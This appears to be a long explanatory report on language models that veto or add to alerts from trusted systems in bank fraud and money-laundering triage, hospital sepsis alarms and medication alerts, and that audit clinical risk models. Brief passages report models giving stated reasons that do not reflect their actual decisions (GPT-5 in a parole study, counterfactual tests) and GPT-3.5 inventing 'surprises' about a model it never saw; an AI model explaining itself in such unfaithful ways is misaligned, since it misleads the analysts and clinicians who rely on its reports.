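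Tan and colleagues also had a language model propose rules each week for borderline payments. Ordinary code admitted a rule only if past outcomes supported it. When this system and the trees each blocked 982 payments, the system had 8.2 points higher sensitivity. Its lead over trees retrained every month was only 3.7 points, which could be due to chance. In another version, the model wrote itself free-text lessons that were not checked against outcomes. That version blocked between 15% and 41% of all payments, depending on the model. The check seems to matter a lot, probably because a lesson can sound sensible but be far too broad.

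The precision figures would not apply to live payments, because the sample kept every confirmed fraud but only some of the legitimate payments. Without the weekly rules, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each caught a smaller share of the frauds than the older model from the same family, so a bank that upgrades its monitor needs to test it again.

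## Language models in banks' money-laundering alert queues

A company such as Coinbase eventually learns from fraud victims' complaints which payments it should have blocked. Money laundering, which disguises the proceeds of crime as honest income, rarely leads to a complaint because the people at both ends of a payment usually want it to go unnoticed. Banks therefore judge their anti-laundering controls mostly by what their own staff concluded about each alert.

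### From a rule to a report

Banks commonly use written rules to look for money laundering, and these rules are the trusted model here. Suppose one rule flags any customer who makes three or more cash deposits of $9,000 to $10,000 within seven days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and splitting a sum to stay below that limit, known as structuring, is a crime. A restaurant owner deposits $9,400, $9,700 and $9,200 in one week, so the software raises an alert and records the rule, the period and the deposits. Other rules look for money that leaves an account soon after it arrives, or for unusual counterparties (the people or firms at the other end of a payment).

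A first-line analyst then reviews the alert, which banks call triage. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes three possible decisions: dismiss the alert, keep monitoring the customer, or escalate the alert for deeper investigation. The analyst looks up the customer's business, earlier alerts and past transactions, and asks whether an innocent explanation fits. If the restaurant has banked about $28,000 in cash every week for years, the analyst will probably dismiss the alert. If its cash deposits doubled after it stopped paying food suppliers, the analyst should escalate it.

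In the full investigation, as the consultancy EY outlines it, staff collect further data, trace patterns in the transactions and decide whether to report the customer to the authorities. US banks do this by filing a suspicious activity report. The report records a suspicion, and the bank may never learn whether that suspicion was right.

A language model in this process could gather the evidence and leave the decision to the analyst, or it could dismiss alerts itself, which is a veto. Either way, it cannot find laundering that no rule flagged, because it receives only the alerts.

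### How many alerts are false

Articles about these systems often state that 90–95% of alerts are false. PYMNTS's *Revolut's AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime* puts the share at "up to 95%" and credits *Retail Banker International*, another trade publication, but gives no underlying data. Torres and colleagues cite industry analyses and an interview study for the more general claim that rules raise many alerts, few of which lead to a report. Interviews are good evidence that staff find many of the alerts useless, but they can't establish a percentage.

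The figure is plausible because laundering, like fraud, is rare. But "up to 95%" is a maximum, and the average could be much lower. The share also depends on where a bank sets its thresholds, as in sanctions screening.

In practice, a "false" alert is usually one that staff closed without filing a report. Some of the customers behind those alerts may have been laundering money, and some of the customers the bank did report were surely innocent. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, find that the efficacy of the whole system of controls is also hard to measure, though they describe the system as expensive and seemingly far from effective.

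Whether 90% or 95% of alerts are false makes a large difference to a monitor that can veto them. There are 19 false alerts for each correct one at 95%, and 9 at 90%. A monitor with the same error rates would therefore lose about twice as many correct alerts for each false one it cleared at 90%. A bank should measure what share of its own alerts are false before basing any decision on the industry figure.

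### A test on synthetic alerts

Torres and colleagues compared six ways of deciding which alerts to escalate. All the data were synthetic. Researchers created the main dataset, SynthAML, by fitting a statistical model to confidential records from Spar Nord, a Danish bank, and using it to generate more than 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts. The study also used AMLSim, a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among ordinary payments. Torres and colleagues trained their systems on the earliest 70% of the alerts and tested them on the latest 20%, because a bank would also have to judge new alerts using older ones.

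The last column of this table, calculated from the study's precision and sensitivity figures, gives the number of harmless alerts each method would escalate in a queue with 100 suspicious alerts.

| Method | Precision | Sensitivity | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or score threshold | 18% | 78% | 355 |
| Boosted trees | 42% | 66% | 91 |
| Neural network using links between accounts | 46% | 71% | 83 |
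| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 134 |
| Language model with evidence retrieval | 49% | 73% | 76 |
| The same with counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 67 |

The rules' 82% share of false alerts doesn't resolve the dispute over the 95% figure, because the rules in this study sorted existing alerts, and both the alerts and their labels were synthetic. The sensitivity figures cover only suspicious alerts, so they exclude laundering that never raised an alert.

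The language model on its own was given a summary of the alert and some of the transactions. It found fewer suspicious alerts than the boosted trees and escalated more harmless ones, so a bank with labelled past alerts would have done better to train a conventional classifier. Torres and colleagues then made two additions to the language model.

**Evidence retrieval.** Software first selects the bank records that match the customer, period and type of alert, and that the analyst may read. It ranks these by relevance and picks a set number of each kind: bank policy, customer details, transactions and similar past cases. The language model must cite the identifiers of the items that support its claims, and must list any contrary or missing evidence separately. Ordinary code then checks that the cited items exist and that the model's amounts and dates match them. If a check fails, the code returns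 a specific error, such as a total that conflicts with a transaction record, and the model tries again.

For the restaurant, the model might receive the bank's guidance on structuring, the owner's stated turnover, a year of deposits and two earlier alerts about other restaurants. This addition accounts for most of the improvement. It raised precision from 31% to 49% and sensitivity from 60% to 73%, and the share of citations that pointed to real evidence rose from 62% to 96%. (The researchers write that their code rejected invented citations from every language-model system, which is hard to square with 38% of them surviving in the simplest one.)

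**Counterfactual checks.** A genuine citation still may not be the reason for the decision, as GPT-5's unreliable justifications in the parole study showed. The second addition tests this by changing the facts:

1. The system takes the main reasons that the language model gave, such as three deposits just under $10,000.
2. The model proposes a small, plausible change to those facts, such as three deposits of $4,000.
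3. A separate validator, which can be a set of rules or a small trained model, scores the changed alert. The system keeps the change only if this score or the resulting decision shifts by enough.
4. The language model assesses the changed alert from scratch, and the system checks that its reasons and citations fit the new facts.

Another version removes a key piece of evidence. The model should then stop citing it and adjust its reasoning or decision in the expected direction. It did so in 76% of these tests with the full system and in 57% with retrieval alone. Even with the full system, an analyst reading the stated reasons would be misled fairly often.

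Compared with the rules, the full system missed three more suspicious alerts out of 100 and escalated 289 fewer harmless ones. By the break-even rule for vetoes, this is worthwhile if a missed alert costs less than about 97 reviews. The full system had a much smaller advantage over retrieval alone, finding two more suspicious alerts and escalating nine fewer harmless ones. The results table gives no margins of error, so the ranking of these two systems is less certain than the gap between either of them and the language model alone.

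It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the language model's judgement. The retrieved evidence included past cases, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments a simple vote among similar cases did about as well as the best language model. The validator may have been a model trained on the same kind of labels as the boosted trees. A fairer comparison would give the boosted trees the similar cases too.

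The validator is a simple model that checks a more capable one, much as in Sha's designs, but it can respond only to facts for which it has an input. Suppose the language model escalates the restaurant's alert because a note in the file records that the restaurant closed in March. Deleting the note should change the decision, but a validator that scores only deposits would give the same result with or without it, so the system would discard the test. The checks therefore work best on reasons the simple model could have found itself and help little with broken-leg cases.

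The synthetic data contained hardly any such cases. SynthAML consists of one table of transactions and one of alerts, so the researchers wrote the policy documents themselves and generated the case summaries from the numbers. An analyst's real file includes onboarding notes, correspondence and news reports, which are the main reason to use a language model. The language model could do better on real files, because they contain information the classifiers can't use, or worse, because they are messy and incomplete. The researchers also don't name the language models they tested, so readers can't tell how far the results lag behind those of current models.

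### Fourteen models and 79 investigations

Bretton AI, a company that sells AI services to banks, released a newer test, L1 AML Bench, in December 2026 ("L1" stands for first-line review). Randall (2026) reports in *Can AI spot AML red flags?* that 14 models worked on 79 cases. A model passed a case only if it made the correct escalation decision and produced an accurate record that a bank could defend to an examiner. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best pass rate, 43%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (40%), Claude Opus 5.5 (37%), GPT-6 Astra (34%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33%).

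Randall treats a pass rate as a detection rate in concluding that AI "catches less than half". Across all the models, the decision matched the human analysts' decision 65% of the time, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. So more than half of the decisions that agreed with the analysts came with an inadequate record. The 28% is more relevant to a bank that wants a draft for an analyst to check, but errors in the decisions matter more if the bank wants to let a model dismiss alerts.

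The 65% figure does not carry over directly to a live queue. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts and its analysts would escalate 500 of them. A program that dismissed every alert would agree with the analysts 95% of the time but be useless. Suppose instead that a language model agrees with the analysts on 65% of the harmless alerts and 65% of those that deserve escalation. It would dismiss 6,175 of the 9,500 harmless alerts and 175 of the 500 that deserve escalation. The bank could accurately report a 64% cut in review workload, even though the model would miss more than a third of the cases that the analysts would have caught. Using the model would be worthwhile only if a missed case cost the bank less than about 36 first-line reviews.

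That calculation assumes equal error rates on both kinds of alert, which may make most of the models look better than they are. Eight of the 14 missed necessary escalations more often than they wrongly flagged harmless activity. In a live queue, staff would have no reason to reopen alerts that a model had wrongly dismissed.

Complex cases were much harder, with the average pass rate falling to 13% when there were ten or more counterparties. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from poor judgement, and the rest came from errors in handling the data. A model might correctly notice that money had passed quickly through several accounts and still conclude that the activity was harmless. Retrieval helped a lot in the study by Torres and colleagues, but improving it would not correct this kind of mistake. A model needs the relevant records before it can judge a case,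 though having them doesn't ensure that it weighs them well.

All 14 models failed the same 24 cases. Some of these were presumably very hard, but the answer key may also contain errors, because it records analysts' judgments of suspicion, made without knowing whether anyone had laundered money. Measuring how often two experienced analysts agree on the same cases would help readers interpret the models' results. A score of 65% is poor if analysts agree 95% of the time, but much closer to human performance if they agree only 75% of the time.

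The ranking is also uncertain because the test had only 79 cases. A 43% pass rate is about 34 passes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 54%, so the leading models' order could easily change with another set of cases.

Bretton AI also has a commercial interest in the result. Its *AI-native managed services for AML* offers to take over a bank's outsourced alert reviews at half the price per case. Low scores for general-purpose models suggest that a bank needs a specialised service built around those models, which is a reason for caution about the exact pass rates. But a company selling AI reviews has little reason to exaggerate how often AI misses necessary escalations.

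In a separate test, Cove Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, gave models from four leading providers 110 expert-written fraud scenarios. Even the best got about one risk rating in three wrong (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*). This is roughly similar to the 65% result, but the resemblance may be a coincidence, because choosing a risk rating is a different task from deciding whether to escalate a laundering alert.

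### What the banks and their suppliers have measured

These results seem to conflict with the success that companies report from using AI agents, partly because the companies mostly report time saved, while the tests measure accuracy.

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), a US bank with $34.6 billion in assets, uses AI agents from Nasdaq Verafin, a maker of financial-crime software. According to Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, the agents halved the time staff spend on sanctions alerts and on enhanced due diligence, the closer examination of higher-risk customers. These tasks are separate from reviewing transaction-monitoring alerts, but the bank says research time for money-laundering alerts has also halved (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*).

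FNBO offers one statement about accuracy. In Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce*, David Dawson, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer, says that in quality checks the agents identify "100% of cases requiring further review". The claim comes without a sample size. If the checks included 30 such cases and the agents missed none, their true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. With 300 cases, the upper limit would be about 1%. An agent could also reach 100% by sending nearly everything for further review, but that is unlikely for the tasks where the bank measured a halved workload.

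The bank's setup determines whether a person or an agent makes the decision. The due-diligence agent makes recommendations for a person to review. For alerts, Nasdaq Verafin also offers "auto-dispositioning", in which an agent gathers the context and either clears the alert or escalates it. Its money-laundering agent currently handles cash-structuring alerts like the restaurant's, and can clear those it rates as low risk. A bank that switches this on gives the agent a veto over alerts, and needs much stronger evidence than it would for an agent that prepares a file. Nasdaq, the parent company, says that more than 650 institutions have adopted its agents, but that figure doesn't show how many let the agents clear alerts.

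FIS, which supplies core software to banks, announced a Financial Crimes AI Agent with Anthropic in May 2026. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, will collect evidence when a case opens, compare the activity with known laundering patterns and bring the riskiest cases to investigators. FIS (2026) promises to shorten investigations "from hours to minutes" in one part of the announcement and from days to minutes in another. These were forecasts, because FIS was still developing the agent with the first two banks, BMO and Amalgamated Bank, and planned a general release for the second half of the year.

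Both companies say investigators will make every decision. That is a safeguard, but an agent that ranks cases also affects which ones receive attention. If investigators have time for only half the queue, ranking a case low can have much the same effect as dismissing it. FIS listed three criteria for evaluating the agent: cost per case, the amount of low-value manual work and review time. It also promises fewer false positives and better-written reports, but none of the three criteria measures how many suspicious cases the agent ranks too low. Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success depends less on getting information faster than on recognising when not to trust what a machine produces, but FIS's criteria would reward only the speed.

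In May 2026, Cetin Duransoy, US chief executive of the financial technology company Revolut, said that AI performs "statistically significantly better than human reviews of the transactions", according to American Banker's *AI beats humans at transaction monitoring, Revolut US CEO says*. Duransoy gave no data and did not say what the AI was better at. A statistically significant difference is one that chance is unlikely to explain, but it can still be tiny. If the AI and people had each reviewed a million transactions, and the AI was correct on 90.1% and people on 90.0%, the difference would be statistically significant.

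The kind of AI is also unclear. Revolut uses agents in its laundering controls, but an older Revolut announcement describes a machine-learning model that gives each user a laundering risk score. Duransoy may have meant that kind of model, a language model or both. People at Revolut now handle the more complex cases, which suggests that the AI settles many simple ones. Comparing their error rates would then be unfair to the human reviewers, because they would have the harder cases. For a fair comparison, Revolut could give both the same random sample of alerts and have experienced investigators judge the decisions without knowing whether a person or the AI made them.

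Bretton AI reports in its marketing that one client's escalations from first-line to enhanced review fell by about 95%. That is an excellent result if analysts had been escalating a great many harmless alerts, but the same drop could occur if the agent were dismissing real laundering. Missed escalations were the more common error for most of the models in the company's benchmark. The client could check for this by reviewing a sample of the dismissed alerts, as Huyut recommends for sanctions alarms.

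US regulators may make it more valuable for banks to count missed escalations. PYMNTS reports that in April 2026 the OCC and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, proposed judging banks' anti-money-laundering controls more by how well they deal with the greatest risks and less by whether banks follow set procedures. A bank that had counted missed escalations would then have a stronger case than one that could show only faster reviews.

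HSBC has published results of this kind for a different design, Google Cloud's *Anti Money Laundering AI*. According to the product's page, HSBC measured over 60% fewer false positives and roughly two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity. If a bank started with 1,000 alerts, 50 of them correct, improvements of that size would leave at most 380 false alerts and 100 to 200 correct ones, so roughly 21% to 34% of the queue would be correct. "Confirmed" presumably means that investigators agreed with the alert, so this figure also measures suspicion.

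HSBC's system is a machine-learned risk score that replaces the rules as the source of alerts, so it can also flag customers the old rules missed. The gain came from changing the trusted model itself. A bank whose rules miss most laundering should probably consider doing the same before it pays for a language model to clear the queue.

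## Language models checking sepsis alarms in hospital

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill quickly, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals use software from Epic, an electronic health records supplier, to recalculate each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hospitals usually find out within days whether an alarm about a patient was right.

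The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a regression formula, similar to a scorecard. The second, released in 2022, uses boosted trees, which are less transparent. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at four US health systems, using thresholds that caught 60% of septic patients. Of the patients the first version flagged, 7–14% had sepsis, compared with 13–26% for the second. As at HSBC, replacing the trusted model brought a large improvement, but even at the best site about three in four of the new model's alarms were false.

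### Counting by patient or by prediction

Published figures for the same software vary widely, partly because researchers count alarms differently. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. With an alarm threshold of 25 out of 100, they found about six false alarms for each correct one when they counted by patient (14.5% correct) and 24 when they counted by prediction (4% correct).

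Counting by patient gives each stay one result. A stay without sepsis is a false alarm if the score ever reached 25, and a stay with sepsis is a hit if the score reached 25 in the eight hours before onset. To count by prediction, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score of the past two hours at each hour of a stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

If a patient's score stays above 25 for 30 hours and the patient then develops sepsis, counting by patient gives one correct alarm, while counting by prediction gives about 8 correct predictions and 22 false ones. If the same patient never develops sepsis, there is one false alarm when counting by patient and 30 when counting by prediction.

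Much of the difference comes from how soon sepsis must begin after a reading for that reading to count as correct. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, only 2–4% of the readings above the threshold were correct if sepsis had to begin within four hours. If it could begin at any time during the stay, 13–26% were correct, the same range as when they counted by patient. So a hospital can't say how many of its alarms are false until it decides how early a warning can come and still be useful.

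Many hospitals mute repeated alarms to limit alert fatigue. At the Boston hospitals, without muting, a reading that preceded sepsis scored higher than one that did not about 62% of the time. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alarm, that fell to 53%, barely better than chance. They suspect that early false alarms silenced later correct ones. A monitor that vetoed early false alarms could therefore help staff receive the later correct ones, as long as vetoed alarms did not start the muting period.

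The measured accuracy of sepsis alarms also depends on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. At a balanced threshold, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis by the usual research definition, compared with 6.8% and 5.9% by two definitions that US agencies use. No threshold brought the share above 50%.

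### A language model for the doubtful scores

Sepsis scores draw on laboratory results, vital signs and other structured records. Heart failure, bleeding or drug withdrawal can make the same measurements abnormal, and a doctor's notes may show which is the cause. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to extract that information at two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego (UCSD).

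Their existing score, COMPOSER, estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is a deep neural network, so the case shows how to combine a score with a monitor, but not how well this works when the score is transparent. COMPOSER has been tested in clinical use, though, and its introduction at the two departments was associated with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis.

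The combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, works as follows:

1. COMPOSER scores each patient every hour. A score above 0.75 raises an alarm whatever the notes contain, and a score below 0.5 raises none.
2. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, the uncertain band, software searches the patient's notes for the five passages most relevant to each of about 50 signs, such as fever, low urine output or a history of fluid loss.
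3. A language model, Mixtral 8x7B, answers whether each sign is present and gives a short reason. It answers three times, and the majority counts.
4. Likelihood calculators use these answers to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it, including pulmonary embolism, pancreatitis and influenza.
5. An alarm goes out if sepsis ranks in the top five and the language model also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

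The calculators use Bayes' rule. For a disease D and signs s1 to sM that the language model found,

P(D | signs) = P(D) × P(s1 | D) × … × P(sM | D) / P(signs).

The formula ranks a disease high if it is common and if patients with it often show the signs in the notes. It treats the signs as independent among patients with the same disease. Fever and raised inflammatory markers, for example, aren't independent, but the system needs only a usable ranking.

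This division of labour avoids a problem seen in the parole study, where GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions. The calculators receive only the yes-or-no answers, so the listed signs determine the ranking. The opaque part is limited to small questions whose answers a nurse can check against the chart.

The language models' answers can still be wrong. *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis* (Shashikumar and Nemati) prints two models' answers for one patient. Mixtral answered "no" for low blood pressure and for a fast pulse, then "yes" for organ dysfunction, citing those same two signs. The smaller Llama-3 8B found no organ dysfunction, although it had cited worsening kidney function as evidence of infection. Each model's answers may conflict because each question comes with its own passages from the notes. Ordinary code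 could catch some of these contradictions.

A simpler version of the calculator, which scored sepsis alone, used a probability of 0.9 for fever given sepsis and 0.05 for low blood pressure given sepsis. The second value is medically odd, because low blood pressure is a classic sign of severe sepsis. The researchers had tuned the values on past cases to improve the alarms, not to estimate how often each sign occurs. But a doctor can see the odd value and question it, which nobody could do with a number inside Mixtral.

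### What the notes added

Shashikumar and colleagues tested the system on past visits from October to December 2023, then ran it in real time for six weeks in May and June 2024 without showing staff the alarms. The real-time test covered 754 visits, 139 of them with sepsis.

| System | Test | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per 1,000 patient-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | Past visits | 72.9% | 22.6% | 37 |
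| With signs of sepsis only | Past visits | 72.1% | 31.9% | 21 |
| With sepsis ranked against other conditions | Past visits | 72.1% | 52.9% | 8.7 |
| COMPOSER alone | Live, silent | 70.8% | 25.1% | 34 |
| With signs of sepsis only | Live, silent | 70.5% | 36.3% | 20 |
| With sepsis ranked against other conditions | Live, silent | 70.8% | 58.2% | 8.6 |

The full system raised about three quarters fewer false alarms per patient-hour in both tests and caught almost the same share of septic patients. The live result matters more because notes are often incomplete while a patient is still in the emergency department. These figures are calculated per patient, and an alarm counts if it came up to 48 hours before onset, so they should be compared with Epic's 13–26%, not its 2–4%.

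In the middle version, the language model also extracted signs and a calculator scored them, but only for sepsis. Most of the further improvement came from considering explanations other than sepsis. This makes medical sense, since a fast pulse and low blood pressure fit sepsis well but can also result from blood loss, for example in a patient who has been vomiting blood.

Shashikumar and colleagues also asked Mixtral directly whether the notes showed sepsis, again only for scores in the uncertain band. Sensitivity on past visits fell to 34.4%, with a positive predictive value of 35.1%. These results are poor, but Mixtral is far behind current models, and a stronger model would be most likely to help with diagnosis. Extracting signs seems easier. With the calculator for sepsis alone, Llama-3 8B performed about as well as the much larger Mixtral, on a server that cost about a fifth as much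 per hour.

### How sensitivity held

The system removed many alarms without losing septic patients overall because the language model's answers can add alarms as well as veto them. A veto can only lower sensitivity, but an added alarm can make up for the loss. COMPOSER alone raises an alarm at a score of 0.6, while the uncertain band starts at 0.5. The language model's answers can therefore add an alarm for scores from 0.5 to 0.6 and veto one that COMPOSER would have raised for scores from 0.6 to 0.75.

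In the live test, COMPOSER alone and the full system each caught about 98 of the 139 septic patients, but these may not have been the same patients. If the vetoes silenced alarms for 15 septic patients and the added alarms found 15 others, the total would not change. The published results don't give separate counts for these two groups, so a hospital cannot tell how safe the vetoes were.

The full system must have needed the language model's answers about the notes to catch more than half of the septic patients it caught. Like the full system, the version that asked Mixtral directly raised an alarm for every score above 0.75, but it caught only 34.4% of septic patients, so no more than 34.4% can have scored above 0.75 in time.

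A veto is less final here than in a bank, because COMPOSER scores the patient again an hour later, when the notes may contain more information. Some vetoes will only have delayed an alarm. Delays can also harm patients with sepsis, and the average sensitivity doesn't measure that harm.

The researchers chose this band because the share of correct alarms within it was low and hardly rose with the score. COMPOSER's score therefore gave little further help in identifying correct alarms, and the notes could add the most information. Another hospital would have to find its own band. With Epic's model, the score threshold needed to catch 60% of septic patients ranged from 14 at one of the four health systems to 37 at another.

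The band also saves computing, since the system called the language model only about ten times a day.

### How far to trust the 58%

The two emergency departments belong to one health system, and 754 visits is a small sample. Given sampling error, the live positive predictive value could be anywhere from about 51% to 66%. Even 51% is far above 25%, so the sample size isn't the main worry.

The scoring rule is a bigger problem. An alarm went out if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five. The study counted any such alarm as correct for a septic patient, but for a patient without sepsis it counted the alarm as false only if sepsis ranked first. An alarm for a patient without sepsis that ranked it third would therefore have reached a nurse without being counted as false.

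The live figures imply about 98 correct alarms and 71 false ones, compared with 98 and 294 for COMPOSER alone. If another 71 false alarms went uncounted, the actual positive predictive value would be 41% instead of 58%. The improvement would disappear only if about 220 went uncounted, which seems unlikely. The version that looked only for signs of sepsis had no ranking for this rule to distort, so its rise in positive predictive value from 25.1% to 36.3% is safer evidence that the notes help.

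The study included only patients whose COMPOSER score exceeded 0.5 at least once. This inflates sensitivity, since a septic patient whose score stayed at 0.4 would count as neither caught nor missed, but it doesn't inflate the positive predictive value, because nobody below 0.5 could set off an alarm in either system.

Using doctors' notes to predict sepsis is also somewhat circular. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, which doctors order when they suspect an infection. A language model that finds this suspicion in the notes may partly be predicting what the doctor is about to order. An alarm is much less useful to a doctor who has already reached the same conclusion.

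In the study, among patients whose doctors had already ordered a blood culture and antibiotics, COMPOSER alone had a positive predictive value of 55.4% on past visits, slightly above the full system's 52.9% for all patients. Knowing that a doctor suspected infection therefore improved positive predictive value about as much as adding the language model did. But the full system reached 80.1% within that group, so the notes seem to add information beyond the doctor's suspicion, unless the scoring rule explains the difference.

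A better test would count only alarms that came before the doctor acted. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's model this way and found that correct alarms came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first relevant order, depending on the site.

Two physicians who co-wrote the study reviewed the charts of 50 patients with false alarms and agreed that 31 of them (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues argue that most of these patients would have benefited from the alarm. That is possible, but the reviewers were judging their own system, and a suspected infection is not a confirmed one. The system also requires such a suspicion for every alarm in the uncertain band, so one would expect many of the false alarms to involve a suspected infection. The other 19 patients either scored above 0.75 or had notes that the language model and the physicians interpreted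 differently.

### Showing the alarms to staff

The same health system switched its live alarms from COMPOSER to COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the 20 months before the change with the 8 months after it. The share of clinicians who answered an alarm with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

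The fall in rejected alarms is encouraging but not surprising, because the new system holds back uncertain alarms when the notes suggest no bacterial infection. Rejections measure whether clinicians found an alarm plausible, but a plausible alarm may add nothing to what they already know.

Alarms rose from about 127 a month before the change (2,539 in total) to about 247 a month after it (1,978 in total), although the silent test had suggested that the number would fall by more than half. Clinicians rejected a smaller share of alarms after the change, but the number they rejected rose from roughly 32–38 a month to 45–54. The departments may have been busier, or may have recorded alarms differently. Without an explanation for the increase, the abstract is weak evidence that staff had fewer false alarms to deal with.

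A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the language model's effect from that of anything else that changed, and the abstract doesn't report deaths or other patient outcomes. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, a randomised trial at two UCSD emergency departments, used a language model to give doctors feedback on their sepsis care, but it did not test alarms. A hospital could measure the language model's effect by randomly assigning shifts to COMPOSER or COMPOSER-LLM.

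### Alerts from written rules

Hospitals also use many alerts based on simple written rules, which are much closer to a transparent trusted model than COMPOSER is. A typical rule warns a doctor who prescribes a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy. Clinicians override more than 90% of medication alerts in some settings, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. A language model could check the notes for a mention that the patient has since taken the drug without trouble, in which case the alert is probably pointless.

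Savage and colleagues tested a similar approach on reminders to prescribe drugs that prevent blood clots. According to the review *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, a language model screened past hospital records to find patients for whom the reminder was appropriate. Unnecessary alerts fell by 20%, and the applicability of the alerts rose by 14.8%. These figures don't measure how many useful reminders the screening removed.

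Pharmacists set a higher standard. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites a study in which pharmacists filtered alerts before doctors saw them, raising the share that were correct from 20.1% to 71%. To do this, they must have removed at least about 90% of the false alerts. Removing only 20% of them would have raised the share to about 24%.

The most detailed test on real prescriptions comes from England, although the language model there reviewed each patient's record as a whole and could not veto alerts. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gave the records of 277 patients to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They chose about a third of the patients because written prescribing rules had flagged them. The model flagged every patient who had a medication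 problem and about one in six of those who had none. It both identified all the problems and proposed the right remedy for only 46.9% of patients.

The sensitivity of 100% may be an overestimate, because a single clinician marked the model's answers and could have overlooked problems that the model also missed. Of the model's errors, failures to account for context outnumbered factual mistakes by six to one. For example, the model applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, or misunderstood how care works in practice.

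That is a bad sign for vetoes, because written rules fail in the same way. A rule can detect that two drugs interact but not that a specialist chose the combination deliberately, and a monitor that also misses this will keep the alert. The input may partly explain the failure, since the records contained only coded entries, without the free-text notes where a doctor would explain an unusual choice.

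A comparison in intensive care also suggests that language models are more likely to add alerts than to remove them. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, ChatGPT-5 flagged significantly more interactions than UpToDate, a rule-based reference tool, and the two agreed only modestly. UpToDate is not a perfect standard, so some of the extra interactions may have been real. But a hospital whose doctors already override most medication alerts would benefit little from a monitor that produces more of them.

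It would be harder to measure how well a model vetoes medication alerts than sepsis alarms, because the records rarely show which medication alerts were right. Normand and colleagues found that patients' medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews that staff had recorded as finding a problem, and after 30.2% of those recorded as finding none. So a later change of medicine does not reliably show whether an alert was right.

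## Searching a clinical risk model for planted flaws

A capable model can audit the trusted model itself, rather than veto each pointless medication alert and leave the faulty rule in place. One audit can cover a whole version of the trusted model, and correcting a fault helps every later patient. But a false alarm from an audit can do more harm than one in a queue of sepsis alarms, because it may lead staff to change a formula that was working.

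### Reading the graphs of an additive model

A generalised additive model has one graph per input, showing how much each value of that input raises or lowers the prediction. The prediction depends only on the sum of these effects, so a reader can inspect the model one graph at a time. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues took a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, wrote out its graphs as lists of ranges and values, and asked GPT-4 for anything surprising. GPT-4 pointed out that the graph for albumin, a blood protein, included negative levels, which are impossible. It also noted that the predicted risk fell at very high levels of creatinine, which usually indicate failing kidneys. It suggested that this was because the data contained too few such patients, or because they had received more intensive care.

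GPT-4 could read such graphs fairly reliably. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 gave the right value for 64 of 75 points and identified the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. When they swapped men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic, GPT-4 described the swapped graph and called it counterintuitive.

However, the older GPT-3.5 listed five surprises about a pneumonia model even though Lengerich and colleagues had not given it any model. A plausible list of surprises therefore does not show that a language model has examined anything. A clinician rated GPT-4's comments on creatinine as accurate and potentially useful, but neither paper measured how many of the surprises were real faults or how many faults GPT-4 missed. Measuring that requires a model whose faults are known in advance.

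### Planting flaws in stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in models trained on records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. The models used 25 facts recorded when a patient joined the trial to predict one of two outcomes: death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs, much like a scorecard), an additive model, boosted trees and a small neural network. They then made three copies of each of the eight models and planted one flaw in each copy.

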